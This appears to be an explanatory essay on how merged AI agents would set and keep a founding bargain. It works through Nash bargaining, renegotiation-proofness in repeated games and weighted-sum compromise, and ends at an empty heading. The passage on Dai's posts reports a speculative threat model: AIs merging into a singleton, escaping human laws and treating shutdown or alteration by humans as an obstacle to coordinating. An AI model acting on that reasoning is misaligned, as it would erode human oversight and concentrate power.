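# Renegotiation-proofness and the lost disagreement point after AI agents merge

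## What do merging agents bargain over, and what is a disagreement point?

In the literature on advanced AI, a merger happens when two or more AI agents with different goals hand their resources to a single successor, the merged agent, and cease to act separately. The merged agent is built to pursue a compromise between their goals, which they set in an agreement called the founding bargain. Each agent accepts this bargain because it expects more from the compromise than from carrying on alone, so what it could have got alone affects the terms. The merger removes that alternative, which leaves open whether anyone could later renegotiate the compromise, and from what starting point.

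No AI systems have yet merged in this sense, so the evidence comes from theory and from human bargains. Today's agents negotiate as separate parties. *PieArena* (2026) ranks language models on realistic negotiations of this kind, and *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) compares the deals agents reach with the predictions of bargaining theory. Engineers use "model merging" for a different procedure, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as combining the parameters of several trained networks into one model that has the skills of each. The networks do not bargain with each other in this procedure.

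### Trading or merging

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list on advanced AI, started from two corporations that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they pay for haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when a firm's managers do not share its owners' interests.

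Dai suggested that two AIs could merge without the lasting agency costs by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. Each would have to verify only once, during construction, that the new AI would pursue the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. If the reasoning holds, a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent that controls everything. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves might instead all adopt the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they had done so. Dai noticed that this alternative could stall when only two blocs remained, because there would be no third party left to check them.

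The idea is also called a values handshake. The forum page *Values handshakes* quotes an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips meeting one that wants to fill it with thumbtacks. Both can predict that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Fighting would waste resources and might leave the winner vulnerable to others, so they replace themselves with a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This is also better than dividing the universe between them, because the successor can use each resource for whichever product it suits better without further trade.

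Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* gives merger as the leading example of how AIs might cooperate more easily than humans do. It draws two consequences. First, AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not count on those laws for the protection that the economist Robin Hanson had hoped they might give. Second, a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also leave it able to coordinate, and an AI that allows a human to shut down or alter it and its successors could seemingly not merge with one that does not. This matters for renegotiation because a founding bargain is worth less to a party if an outsider can rewrite the successor afterwards. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai's list from November 2025, still includes the concentration of power that high coordination ability could bring.

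All this assumes that agents have utility functions they can read out, compare and add together. A neural network's goals may be spread through its parameters in a form that nobody can isolate, and an agent with no stable utility function has nothing definite to add. Bargaining theory idealises people in a similar way. A more immediate problem is that the proposal doesn't explain how the two AIs choose a deal. Merging only enforces the deal, and Dai's "weighted average" doesn't specify the weights.

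### The choice the agents face

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. It values a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so an even chance of 1 or 0 is worth 0.5. In *The Bargaining Problem*, which founded the modern theory, Nash (1950) stressed that such a function has no natural zero or unit. If u describes an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, so a payoff of 0.8 for one agent and 0.6 for another does not show that the first is better off.

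With two agents, A and B, each possible outcome can be plotted as a point (uA, uB), where uA and uB are the agents' utilities. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which neither agent can gain without the other losing. Two competent agents should end up on it, since from any point inside they could both do better. But the frontier usually contains many points, and moving along it helps one agent at the other's expense. Merging agents bargain over which of these points the merged agent will aim for. The choice takes the form of weights, by which the merged agent multiplies the original utility functions before adding them.

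The disagreement point, written (dA, dB), is the pair of payoffs the parties get if they fail to agree. Nash set this "no cooperation" outcome to zero for both parties, since the zero of a utility function is arbitrary. A bargaining solution measures each party's gain from this point. An agent will refuse any merger that leaves it worse off than not merging. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) applies this condition to AIs that can foresee what their successor would do.

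An outside option is what a party can get by leaving the relationship. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a woman negotiating the sale of her house while holding a fixed offer from another buyer. Taking that offer would end the negotiation for good. Negotiators call the best such alternative a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", and *PieArena* defines it as the highest value among a party's outside options. The BATNA often serves as the disagreement point, but the two can differ, most obviously when a party also has an inside option. An inside option is a payoff the party collects while the relationship continues without agreement.

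### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash proposed a rule for picking one point from the frontier. Among all feasible outcomes that leave neither party below its disagreement payoff, choose the one that maximises

(uA − dA)(uB − dB),

the product of the two gains. Multiplying gains may look arbitrary. Nash's argument for it was that no other rule meets a short list of conditions, which modern treatments set out as four axioms:

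- Efficiency: the solution never picks an outcome if another feasible outcome is better for both parties.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set and the disagreement point look the same from both sides, the parties get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: rewriting a party's utility function in different units, or with a different zero, does not change which outcome the rule selects.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes that the rule did not select become unavailable, and the disagreement point stays put, the selection stays the same.

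The proof starts by rescaling the utility functions, which scale invariance allows, so that the disagreement point lies at (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product at (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and otherwise delivered (1, 1) would have a product above 1, contradicting the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric square with one edge along the line uA + uB = 2. If every point in that square were available, efficiency and symmetry would leave only (1, 1). Going from the square back to the real feasible set removes only outcomes that the rule had not selected, so (1, 1) remains the solution.

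Nash's example has two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter a few possessions but have no money. Their disagreement point is to keep what they own. Under the rule, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would be 56.

A second argument for the rule comes from modelling the haggling itself. In *ECO2030*, a graduate lecture, Osborne (2018) considers two parties who take turns making offers, with some chance after each refusal that the talks collapse. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the deal they reach approaches the Nash solution. Osborne warns that anyone applying this result should set the disagreement point at what the parties get if the talks collapse for reasons beyond their control, not at what a party gets by choosing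 to walk out.

In Alexander's example of two AIs, the split depends on the disagreement point. Suppose each AI's utility is the fraction of the universe devoted to its product, and a war would destroy a fifth of everything. Fighting would be worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the first AI and 0.32 to the second. Peace saves the 0.2 that war would destroy, and the Nash solution divides that saving equally, so the result is 58–42 instead of 60–40. Nash's 1950 model does not cover such cases, because it assumes that neither party can affect the other's welfare without consent. When that assumption fails, an agent has a reason to arm itself just to get better terms.

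### Two agents and one unit of resources

In a simpler case without threats, A and B divide one unit of resources, and each one's utility is the square root of the amount that serves its goals. If A gets x, then uA = √x and uB = √(1 − x), so the Pareto frontier is the quarter-circle uA² + uB² = 1. Without a deal, A could secure 36% of the resources and the rest would go to waste, so A's outside option is worth √0.36 = 0.6 and B's is worth 0.

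If a failure to agree is final and leaves each agent with its outside option, the disagreement point is (0.6, 0). The Nash solution then maximises (uA − 0.6)uB along the quarter-circle. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2uA² − 0.6uA − 1 = 0, whose positive root is uA ≈ 0.873. The equation of the frontier then gives uB ≈ 0.488. A's share of the resources is the square of its payoff, or about 76%.

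| A's share of resources | uA | uB | Product of gains from (0.6, 0) | Product of gains from (0, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36% | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.480 |
| 50% | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.076 | 0.500 |
| 65% | 0.806 | 0.592 | 0.122 | 0.477 |
| 76% | 0.873 | 0.488 | 0.133 | 0.426 |
| 90% | 0.949 | 0.316 | 0.110 | 0.300 |

A does so well because an even split gives it a gain of only 0.107 over its outside option, while B gains 0.707. Moving one more percentage point of the resources to A raises A's gain by nearly 7% and lowers B's by about 1%, so the product of the gains rises. It keeps rising until A has 76% of the resources, where the two percentage changes are equal in size. If both outside options were 0, the changes would be equal at the even split, so the Nash solution would be 50/50.

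A's larger share depends on a real risk that the talks fail for good, leaving A with 0.6 and B with nothing. If A could walk out whenever it liked but there were no risk of the talks collapsing by themselves, Muthoo's outside option principle would apply: an outside option improves a party's terms only if it is worth more than the party would get without it. A would get 0.707 from an even split, so B could ignore a threat to leave for 0.6.

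Suppose A and B agree on 76/24 and merge. They choose weights that make the merged agent select that division, and they hand over everything they have. Bill and Jack still own things after their swap and could in principle trade them again, but A has no holdings left and no longer exists as a separate agent that could secure 36% alone. A got 26 percentage points more than an even split only because it had that option. Anyone who recalculated the division after the merger, with neither side having anything to fall back on, would arrive at 50/50, so it is unclear whether A's share is still secure.

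## What makes an agreement renegotiation-proof in a repeated game?

Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties would never all prefer to replace it. They have mostly studied players who stay separate and meet repeatedly, with no court to enforce their promises. Such players are very unlike a merged agent, but they show what it takes for a deal like the 76/24 split to last.

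In a repeated game, the same players play the same one-shot game over and over, and each can base its next action on everything that has happened so far. The game usually has no last round. A payoff one round away counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is near 1 for patient players. If a player gets g₁ in the first round, g₂ in the second and so on, its average payoff is (1 − δ)(g₁ + δg₂ + δ²g₃ + …), so a player who gets 2 in every round has an average payoff of 2.

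A strategy is a plan that covers every possible history. Strategies form an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect if this also holds from every later point onwards, including points that the players would reach only if someone broke the agreement. A continuation is what the strategies prescribe from a given point onwards. Subgame perfection rules out empty threats by one player, since no player would gain by abandoning a punishment on its own. However, both players might still prefer to abandon it together.

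### A threat that hurts everyone

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) illustrates the problem with a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell below lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. In the repeated game, they can agree to cooperate until somebody defects and to defect forever after that. A player who keeps to this agreement gets 2 on average, while one who cheats gets 3 once and 0 from then on, an average of 3(1 − δ). A player gains nothing by cheating if 3(1 − δ) ≤ 2, which means δ ≥ 1/3. The threat is subgame-perfect, because a player who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than defect too.

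Suppose player 1 cheats and the players can talk before the next round. Carrying out the threat would give each of them 0 forever, while going back to cooperating would give each 2 per round, so both prefer to cooperate. But a player who expects to be forgiven will cheat, since 3 now and 2 afterwards is better than 2 throughout. The threat therefore no longer deters anyone.

In lecture notes with the same title, Ray (2006) quantifies this with a two-round example. In the first round, the players can get 4 each by cooperating, though either could get 5 by cheating. The second round has one equilibrium worth 3 to each player and another worth 1 to each. Suppose they agree to play the better one only if nobody cheats. Ignoring discounting, cooperation is then worth 4 + 3 = 7 and cheating is worth 5 + 1 = 6. But if they can talk again before the second round, they will choose the better equilibrium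 whatever happened in the first. Cheating is then worth 5 + 3 = 8, so they no longer cooperate. The best they can do is 3 in each round, for a total of 6, so being able to renegotiate leaves each of them 1 worse off.

### Weak renegotiation-proofness

One continuation strictly Pareto-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations strictly Pareto-dominates another. The whole equilibrium counts as a continuation, since it is what the strategies prescribe from the first round onwards. Farrell and Maskin arrived at this condition independently of Bernheim and Ray's *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (1989).

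The comparison stays inside a single agreement because, by accepting the agreement, the players have accepted each of its continuations as something they could credibly do. If it prescribes a bad continuation after one history and a better one after another, they can switch to the better one. Permanent defection fails for this reason, since the strategies lead to (0, 0) after a defection but (2, 2) if nobody has defected.

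Farrell and Maskin's condition limits how much the past can matter without making it irrelevant. If the past couldn't matter at all, players could never punish anyone, and repetition would not help them cooperate. Under the condition, the past can determine which continuation the players follow when they disagree about which is better, but it can't hold them to a continuation when both prefer another that the agreement already contains.

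### One round of penance

A punishment can survive this test if the innocent player likes it. Suppose the players agree to cooperate in every round. If one of them defects, it must do penance in the next round by cooperating while the other defects, and then both go back to cooperating. A player who skips its penance must do it in the following round. An innocent player who fails to defect during the other's penance must do penance next. If both defect when they should be cooperating, a fixed rule has to pick which of them does penance, and Farrell and Maskin pick player 2.

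There are two temptations to check:

- Cheating on cooperation gains 1 now (3 instead of 2) and costs 3 in the next round (−1 instead of 2). It doesn't pay if 3δ ≥ 1.
- Skipping penance gains 1 now (0 instead of −1) and also costs 3 in the next round (−1 instead of 2). Again it doesn't pay if 3δ ≥ 1.

Both conditions hold when δ is at least 1/3. The innocent player has no reason to interfere, since it gets 3 by defecting during the other's penance and would get 2 by cooperating.

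At the start of a penance, the cheater's average payoff is −(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3δ − 1, and the innocent player's is 3(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3 − δ. With δ = 0.5, the possible continuations after player 1 cheats compare as follows.

| What follows the cheating | Player 1 | Player 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgiveness | 2 | 2 |
| Permanent defection | 0 | 0 |
| One round of penance by player 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Player 1 would like to skip the penance, but player 2 would refuse because skipping it would lower player 2's payoff by 0.5. Neither continuation dominates the other, so the agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof.

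The threshold of 1/3 is the same as for permanent defection, so in this game the players lose nothing by being able to renegotiate. Farrell and Maskin had claimed in early notes that cooperation would not survive renegotiation. Van Damme (1986) showed that it does in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, using punishments that always benefit the punisher. Farrell and Maskin (1989) accepted the correction and generalised the result in a short reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*.

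### Why lopsided deals are harder to protect

Farrell and Maskin give a general condition for when patient players can sustain target payoffs (v₁, v₂), both above what the players could guarantee themselves, with an agreement that passes the weak test. It is enough that each player can be punished in a way that holds it below its target in each round, even if it makes its best reply, while giving the punisher at least the punisher's own target. The condition is also necessary, apart from some borderline cases. Penance meets it in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player facing a defector can get at most 0 while the defector gets 3.

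Many games have no punishment that good. In a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Farrell and Maskin set production costs at zero and the price at 2 minus total output, so the most the firms can earn together is 1. Without renegotiation, patient firms could sustain any division of this profit that gave both a positive share.

Suppose firm 1's share is 5%. Firm 2 can punish it by flooding the market, but firm 2 must keep earning at least 0.95 or it too will want to call the punishment off. That limits its output to about 1.22. Firm 1 can then earn about 0.15 by choosing its best reply, three times what it gets under the deal, so the punishment doesn't deter it. Under the weak test, each firm needs more than a ninth of the profit. A party with a very small share has little to lose, and the other party can't hurt it enough without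 earning less than it does under the deal.

### Strong renegotiation-proofness

The weak test only compares an agreement's continuations with each other, so some very poor agreements pass. If both players defect in every round regardless of history, every continuation gives them (0, 0), so none is better than another and the agreement passes. Players who could talk would surely notice the penance agreement, which gives them 2 each.

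Farrell and Maskin therefore call an equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if it is weakly renegotiation-proof and no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium strictly Pareto-dominates any of its continuations. The second condition compares the agreement with others the players might switch to. Perpetual defection fails this test when δ is at least 1/3. The penance agreement passes because its continuations all lie on the Pareto frontier. During a penance, the payoffs are a mixture of (−1, 3) and (2, 2), and no feasible outcome is better than such a mixture for both players.

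The table gives the efficient outcomes that patient players can sustain in three of Farrell and Maskin's examples. In a Bertrand duopoly, two firms set prices, and the one with the lower price takes the market.

| Game | Without renegotiation | Weak test | Strong test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Any with both payoffs above 0 | Same | Same |
| Cournot duopoly | Any split with both shares above 0 | Each share above 1/9 | Each share above 1/4 |
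| Bertrand duopoly | Any split with both shares above 0 | Each share above about 0.318 | None |

In the Bertrand duopoly, no agreement passes the strong test. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, explain how this can happen. Even the best agreements may need punishments to sustain them, and both players may prefer another weakly renegotiation-proof agreement to those punishments.

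Farrell and Maskin concede that the strong test may be too demanding. An agreement can fail it because the players would prefer a rival, even one they would later abandon. Under Bernheim and Ray's looser definition, a set of continuations is acceptable if it beats every rival that beats it, either directly or through a chain of other sets. Such a set always exists, but the players may still both prefer a rival to it.

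Letting the players pay each other can also solve the existence problem. In Baliga and Evans's model, a cheater can pay a fine to its victim. If the players are patient and have enough money, strongly renegotiation-proof agreements exist and are all close to efficient. However, any efficient division meets the requirement if it gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves. Renegotiation-proofness is therefore no reason to prefer an even split to a lopsided one, and the players still have to settle their shares in the original bargain.

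### When efficient agreements exist

Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, studied agreements without side payments. They proved that in almost every two-player game with finitely many actions, sufficiently patient players have at least one efficient agreement that is weakly renegotiation-proof. "Almost every" means that some arbitrarily small change to the payoffs would remove any exception. The agreement is efficient as a whole, but some of its punishments may be inefficient.

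One exception is a version of stone-scissors-paper in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0 and both get 0 if they tie. The players could average about 1/2 each by taking turns winning, but they can't credibly enforce this. Whatever player 2 earns while punishing player 1, player 1 could earn at least as much with its best reply, and the same is true with the roles reversed. No credible punishment therefore leaves the punished player with less than the other. The players can only choose at random, so they tie a third of the time and average 1/3 each.

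These results assume that players can observe the probabilities with which others randomise, as well as the resulting actions. *Contestable Norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2018) describes a game in which no efficient agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof when randomising is private. A player will randomise only if it is indifferent between the actions. When others see only the action, what happens next has to depend on that action to keep the player indifferent. One continuation may then be better for both players than another, which the weak test forbids.

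Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a false step in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their general condition. They had assumed that players who randomise independently could produce a certain mixture of payoffs, but Günther gave a game in which the players would have to coordinate their randomising to do so. The published correction, *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* by Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), restores the result under slightly more demanding conditions. Evans and Maskin's proof uses the same theorem, so it relies on this correction. The checks above are enough to establish the penance agreement without the theorem.

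### Would the players really renegotiate?

Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, doubted that players would always accept an offer to start afresh. Suppose one of them has cheated and both would now rather return to the start of the agreement than carry out the punishment. If they return, they will face the same temptation the next time someone cheats, and will presumably give in again. They would therefore be returning to an agreement they wouldn't enforce. Pearce thought that players who see this will not renegotiate.

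As Farrell and Maskin describe Pearce's test, a punishment can be credible even if it is worse for both players than cooperation. It fails only if some other self-enforcing agreement, even at that agreement's worst moment, would be better for both. Permanent defection still fails in the prisoner's dilemma when δ is above 1/3, because the penance agreement is worth more than 0 to both players even at the start of a penance. Under Pearce's test, the welfare that players lose to renegotiation approaches zero as they become very patient.

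Safronov and Strulovici question whether players will propose an improvement at all. The definitions so far compare payoffs and assume that players will reach any agreement they both prefer. In Safronov and Strulovici's model, a player sometimes gets a chance to propose a new agreement at the end of a round. If the other player accepts, the new agreement takes effect. If not, the existing norm determines what happens next, and under that norm the proposal itself can count as an offence.

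In one example, two coworkers, Ann and Bob, get 0.5 each under a poor arrangement, and Ann considers proposing one worth 1 to each. Suppose that under the current norm, a refusal leads to a future worth 2 to Bob and 0 to Ann. Bob would refuse, so Ann doesn't propose it. If the norm treats Bob's proposals the same way, he doesn't propose it either. The poor arrangement lasts even though both want to replace it and are patient, fully informed and free to talk. Similarly, legislators sometimes hold back a bill because they expect others to amend it into something worse than the existing law.

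When players are patient and can make proposals often, how bad such an arrangement can get depends on how far their interests conflict. Each player has a favourite outcome among those that give every player at least what it could guarantee itself. If the players' favourites differ, an arrangement can last as long as it gives each player more than it would get at the other's favourite. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player's favourite outcome leaves the other with 0, so even an arrangement worth 0.1 to each can last. The strong test would allow only outcomes on the Pareto frontier.

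The two approaches also differ on side payments. Baliga and Evans find that side payments make efficient agreements possible, while Safronov and Strulovici find that they can keep bad agreements in place, because players can follow a norm of fining anyone who proposes a change and giving the money to whoever refuses it. This disagreement turns on whether players can penalize someone for a failed proposal. Miller and Watson, whose theory of disagreement makes cooperation depend on what players would do if talks failed, assume that they cannot. No theorem settles which assumption is right, because it concerns how players interpret a proposal.

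*Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov, 2025) describes a newer model, also with Strulovici, in which talks are more cooperative. The players always agree on efficient cooperation whenever they can talk, and they keep punishments as short as they can without encouraging cheating. For some games that need inefficient punishments, this leaves essentially one outcome, in which each player's payoff is proportional to what it could gain by deviating. A player who could gain nothing by deviating would presumably get nothing. The prediction doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where penance is already efficient.

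### What every version presupposes

For all their differences, these theories share four assumptions, and a merger could remove any of them.

- There are at least two players. Renegotiation needs someone to agree with, and a punishment like penance needs someone other than the cheater to insist on it. Most of the results cover exactly two players, because in a larger group some members could strike a new deal without the rest.
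- The players have separate payoffs. If they ranked all outcomes alike, the best outcome for one would be the best for all, and nobody would gain by departing from it. Penance works because the innocent player gains from what the cheater gives up.
- The players have separate actions. Each controls something that affects the other and can use it differently depending on what the other has done. In the penance agreement, one player defects while the other cooperates.
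- There is a future in which punishment is possible. The players must care enough about later rounds, which in the prisoner's dilemma means a δ of at least 1/3. They must also have more than one credible way to continue, so that a cheater can end up with a worse one. Ray's players have a second round, but they lose their only punishment once they can talk before it.

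## Why might a merged agent have nothing to renegotiate?

The worry is that someone might recalculate A's 76% after the merger, when neither side has anything to fall back on. One reply is that a well-built merged agent would never have a reason to recalculate it.

Once A and B have chosen a point on the Pareto frontier, they can reach it by building a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utility functions, with the weights chosen to produce that point. That agent controls all the resources, and its utility function already determines how to divide them.

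### Why a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved that a compromise between utility functions must be a weighted sum if it meets one modest condition. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses a version of this theorem to study compromise between agents too far apart to communicate. The condition is that if every original agent finds one option at least as good as another, the compromise function must rank it at least as high. If the original agents and their successor all maximise expected utility, the successor's utility function must then be equivalent to

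wA uA + wB uB,

where wA and wB are the weights and neither is negative.

If A and B are each indifferent between two options, the condition requires the compromise function to rank them equally, so its value can depend only on uA and uB. Under uA, uB and the compromise function alike, the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes. A given rise in uA must therefore change the compromise function by the same amount from any starting point, and the same goes for uB. This means the compromise function must be a weighted sum of uA and uB, plus a constant that doesn't affect choices. The weight on uA can't be negative, because the function would then fall when A gained and B lost nothing, which the condition rules out.

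The theorem does not determine the size of the weights, but every point on the frontier is a best choice under some weights. In the example of A and B, the weights for a point on the quarter-circle come from the slope of the tangent at that point.

Treutlein argues against setting the weights by putting the utility functions on a common scale, such as equal variance, because an agent can end up worse off than it would be with no deal. If A could secure 64% of the resources alone, worth 0.8 to it, equal weights would give it only 0.707 and it would refuse to merge, so the agents still have to bargain over the weights.

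The founders should use the same weights everywhere, whatever weights they agree on. Treutlein proves this for agents whose utilities are sums of contributions from each agent's actions, provided their frontiers are smooth. Suppose founders A and B each built a successor, with different weights. The first successor could produce 2 more units of utility for B by giving up 1 for A, while the second could trade utility between them one for one. If the first made that trade and the second gave up 1.5 units for B to produce 1.5 for A, both founders would gain 0.5.

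The same reasoning applies to one successor whose weights change over time. Suppose the merged agent has one unit of resources to divide in each of two equally important periods, and its weights lead it to give A 76% in the first and 50% in the second, with the rest going to B. A's average utility is then 0.790 and B's is 0.598. If the merged agent gave A 62.4% in both periods, A would still average 0.790 but B would get 0.613. Planning to reset the weights later would therefore leave B worse off without helping A. Letting a coin toss choose between the two divisions would reduce B's expected utility by the same amount.

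### Where the outside options go

At the Nash solution, a tiny move along the frontier leaves the product of the gains unchanged, because one gain rises by the same percentage as the other falls. If A's utility rises by a small amount a and B's falls by b, then

a/(uA − dA) = b/(uB − dB).

The merged agent will choose the same point if this move also leaves its weighted sum unchanged, which means wA a = wB b. Both equations hold when each founder's weight is inversely proportional to its gain from the merger, so that wA is proportional to 1/(uA − dA) and wB is proportional to 1/(uB − dB).

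In the example, A gains 0.873 − 0.6 = 0.273 and B gains 0.488. The reciprocals of these gains are about 3.66 and 2.05. Scaling them to add up to 1 gives weights of 0.64 for A and 0.36 for B. (A could also secure 36% of the resources alone, but this is a coincidence.) The table shows how the weights change with A's outside option when B has none.

| Share A could secure alone | A's gain | B's gain | Weights (A, B) | A's share after the merger |
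| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.50, 0.50 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.380 | 0.561 | 0.60, 0.40 | 69% |
| 36% | 0.273 | 0.488 | 0.64, 0.36 | 76% |
| 64% | 0.135 | 0.355 | 0.72, 0.28 | 87% |

A weight of 0.64 does not measure how much A matters, because the weight depends on the scale of A's utilities. Multiplying those utilities by 100 would multiply A's gain by 100 and shrink its weight to match, but the division would stay the same.

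The merged agent also can't work out from its weights what each founder would have got alone. If A could have secured 43% alone and B 1%, their gains would have been about 0.217 and 0.388. The ratio between these gains is the same as before, so the weights and the division would also have been the same. The merged agent doesn't need to know the outside options, because it can decide what to do from the weights alone.

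### Why the merged agent keeps to its plan

An agent that maximises the expected value of a fixed weighted sum is dynamically consistent, which means it still wants to carry out its earlier plan when the time comes. The plan covers every situation that might arise. Suppose one situation has a 10% chance of arising, and when it does, the agent finds a course of action worth 0.2 more than the planned one. Including that action in the original plan would have made the plan worth 0.02 more, so the original plan wasn't the best available. An agent that chose the best plan will therefore find nothing better later, as long as it keeps the same utility function and updates its beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability.

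The merged agent can consider changing its weights, but it would judge the result by its present weights. With weights of 0.64 and 0.36, it values the 76/24 division at 0.734 and an even split at 0.707, so it would turn down a proposal to make the weights equal.

Learning what A or B could have secured alone does not change the merged agent's preferences. Suppose it discovers that A could have secured only 20%. A new Nash calculation would give A 69%, as the table shows, but the merged agent maximises its own utility function, which still ranks 76/24 first. If it learns something new about what it can achieve, for instance that B's goals now take fewer resources, it changes its actions but keeps its weights.

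Treutlein's model assumes that agents won't change their compromise when they learn more about their situation, which Treutlein considers plausible if they can commit themselves or if they never learn enough to matter. A successor with fixed weights would provide that commitment.

But even a single agent can abandon its earlier plans. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who spreads consumption over time and cares less about satisfaction the further away it is. In Strotz's model, a person who keeps reconsidering their original plan will stick to it only if they discount the future at a constant rate.

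Suppose a person gives satisfaction a year away 0.5 times the weight of satisfaction now, and satisfaction two years away 0.4 times the weight. In 1956, they give 1957 a weight 1.25 times that of 1958. When 1957 arrives, they give it twice the weight of 1958, so they consume more that year than they had planned. If each year of delay instead multiplied the weight by 0.8, the ratio would be 1.25 in both years. People who foresee that they will abandon their plans can bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan that they would actually follow.

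### Passing the test or escaping it

There are two arguments that a merged agent has nothing to renegotiate. The first is that the founding bargain is renegotiation-proof. The second is that the test of renegotiation-proofness no longer applies, because only one player is left.

We can apply the test by judging outcomes with A's and B's original utility functions, even though neither agent still exists. At every later point, the merged agent follows the available plan with the highest weighted sum of the two utilities. A plan that was better by both utility functions would have a higher sum, so no such plan is available. The bargain therefore passes even Farrell and Maskin's strong test, which compares an agreement only with others that the players could enforce.

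But the test rules out only changes that both sides would welcome, so an even split or any other division on the frontier would also pass. In a repeated game, the player who would lose from a change can refuse it, but after a merger A can't refuse anything, and only the merged agent's weights protect A's share.

The renegotiation-proofness test no longer applies because the merged agent has nobody to renegotiate with. This is true however good or bad the bargain is, even if the founders made the wasteful choice of weights that change over time. But if parts of the merged agent could pursue A's goals and B's goals separately, it would not really be a single player, and the bargain would have to pass the test.

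### What a test for one agent looks like

Strotz's consumer has nobody else to bargain with and still abandons plans, so it makes sense to ask which plans a single agent would keep. Farrell and Maskin's weak test, which forbids any continuation from dominating another, has a natural equivalent for a single agent. Because a single agent has only one payoff, a continuation dominates any other that is worth less, so a plan passes only if all its continuations are worth the same.

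Kocherlakota (1996), in *Reconsideration-proofness*, developed a test of this kind for an agent with inconsistent preferences over an infinite future. Nozawa (2015), in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, restates its three requirements. The strategy must be subgame-perfect when we treat the agent at each point as a separate decision-maker. It must be worth the same after every history, because otherwise the agent would switch from a worse continuation to a better one. Finally, no other strategy that meets both requirements may be worth more.

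In one of Nozawa's examples, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 in every period. Its payoff for each period is that period's number minus the next period's number. The best plan at the start is to pick 1 and then 0 forever. But in the next period the agent faces the same choice and wants to pick 1 again.

Repeating the last number, whatever it was, is a reconsideration-proof strategy. It is worth 0 after every history, and the agent gains nothing by picking a higher number because it will then have to repeat it. No strategy can be worth the same positive amount after every history, because each number would have to be lower than the last by that amount, and the agent would soon run out of numbers. The agent settles for 0 because it wouldn't carry out the plan it likes best.

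A merged agent with fixed weights and a constant discount rate passes the test of renegotiation-proofness if it faces the same options in every period. Its best plan is worth the same whatever has happened before, and no other plan is worth more. If its preferences shift over time, the test can rule out the plan its founders wanted.

This makes one agent at different times look rather like several players, and some theorists treat the two problems together. Asheim's *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency* (1997) applies the same general concept to one person's planning and to renegotiation between several people. Ales and Sleet's *Revision proofness* (2014) considers a dynasty of players, where a revision-proof strategy must withstand several members departing from it together.

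Passing such a test may not mean much. Ales and Sleet find that a path fails if the only way to sustain it is to threaten something worse than an available alternative. In an important class of games, however, carefully choosing what would happen after a departure from the path can make many, and sometimes all, subgame-perfect paths revision-proof.

The test may also give no answer. Frug and Gavan (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Stability-Based Equilibria in Infinite Horizon*, describe a version that sorts equilibria into good and bad. A good equilibrium leads only to other good ones, and the players never want to switch to a different good one. A bad equilibrium leads, at least sometimes, to a point where the players would switch to a good one.

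Frug and Gavan give an example in which every equilibrium can be classified as revision-proof or not if the game has a last round, but none can be if the game goes on forever. Their example has two players, one of whom gradually learns about the world and advises the other, so it doesn't show that a merged agent would have the same problem. But it is a reason not to assume that a test designed for finite games will work for an agent with no planned end.

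### What the argument assumes

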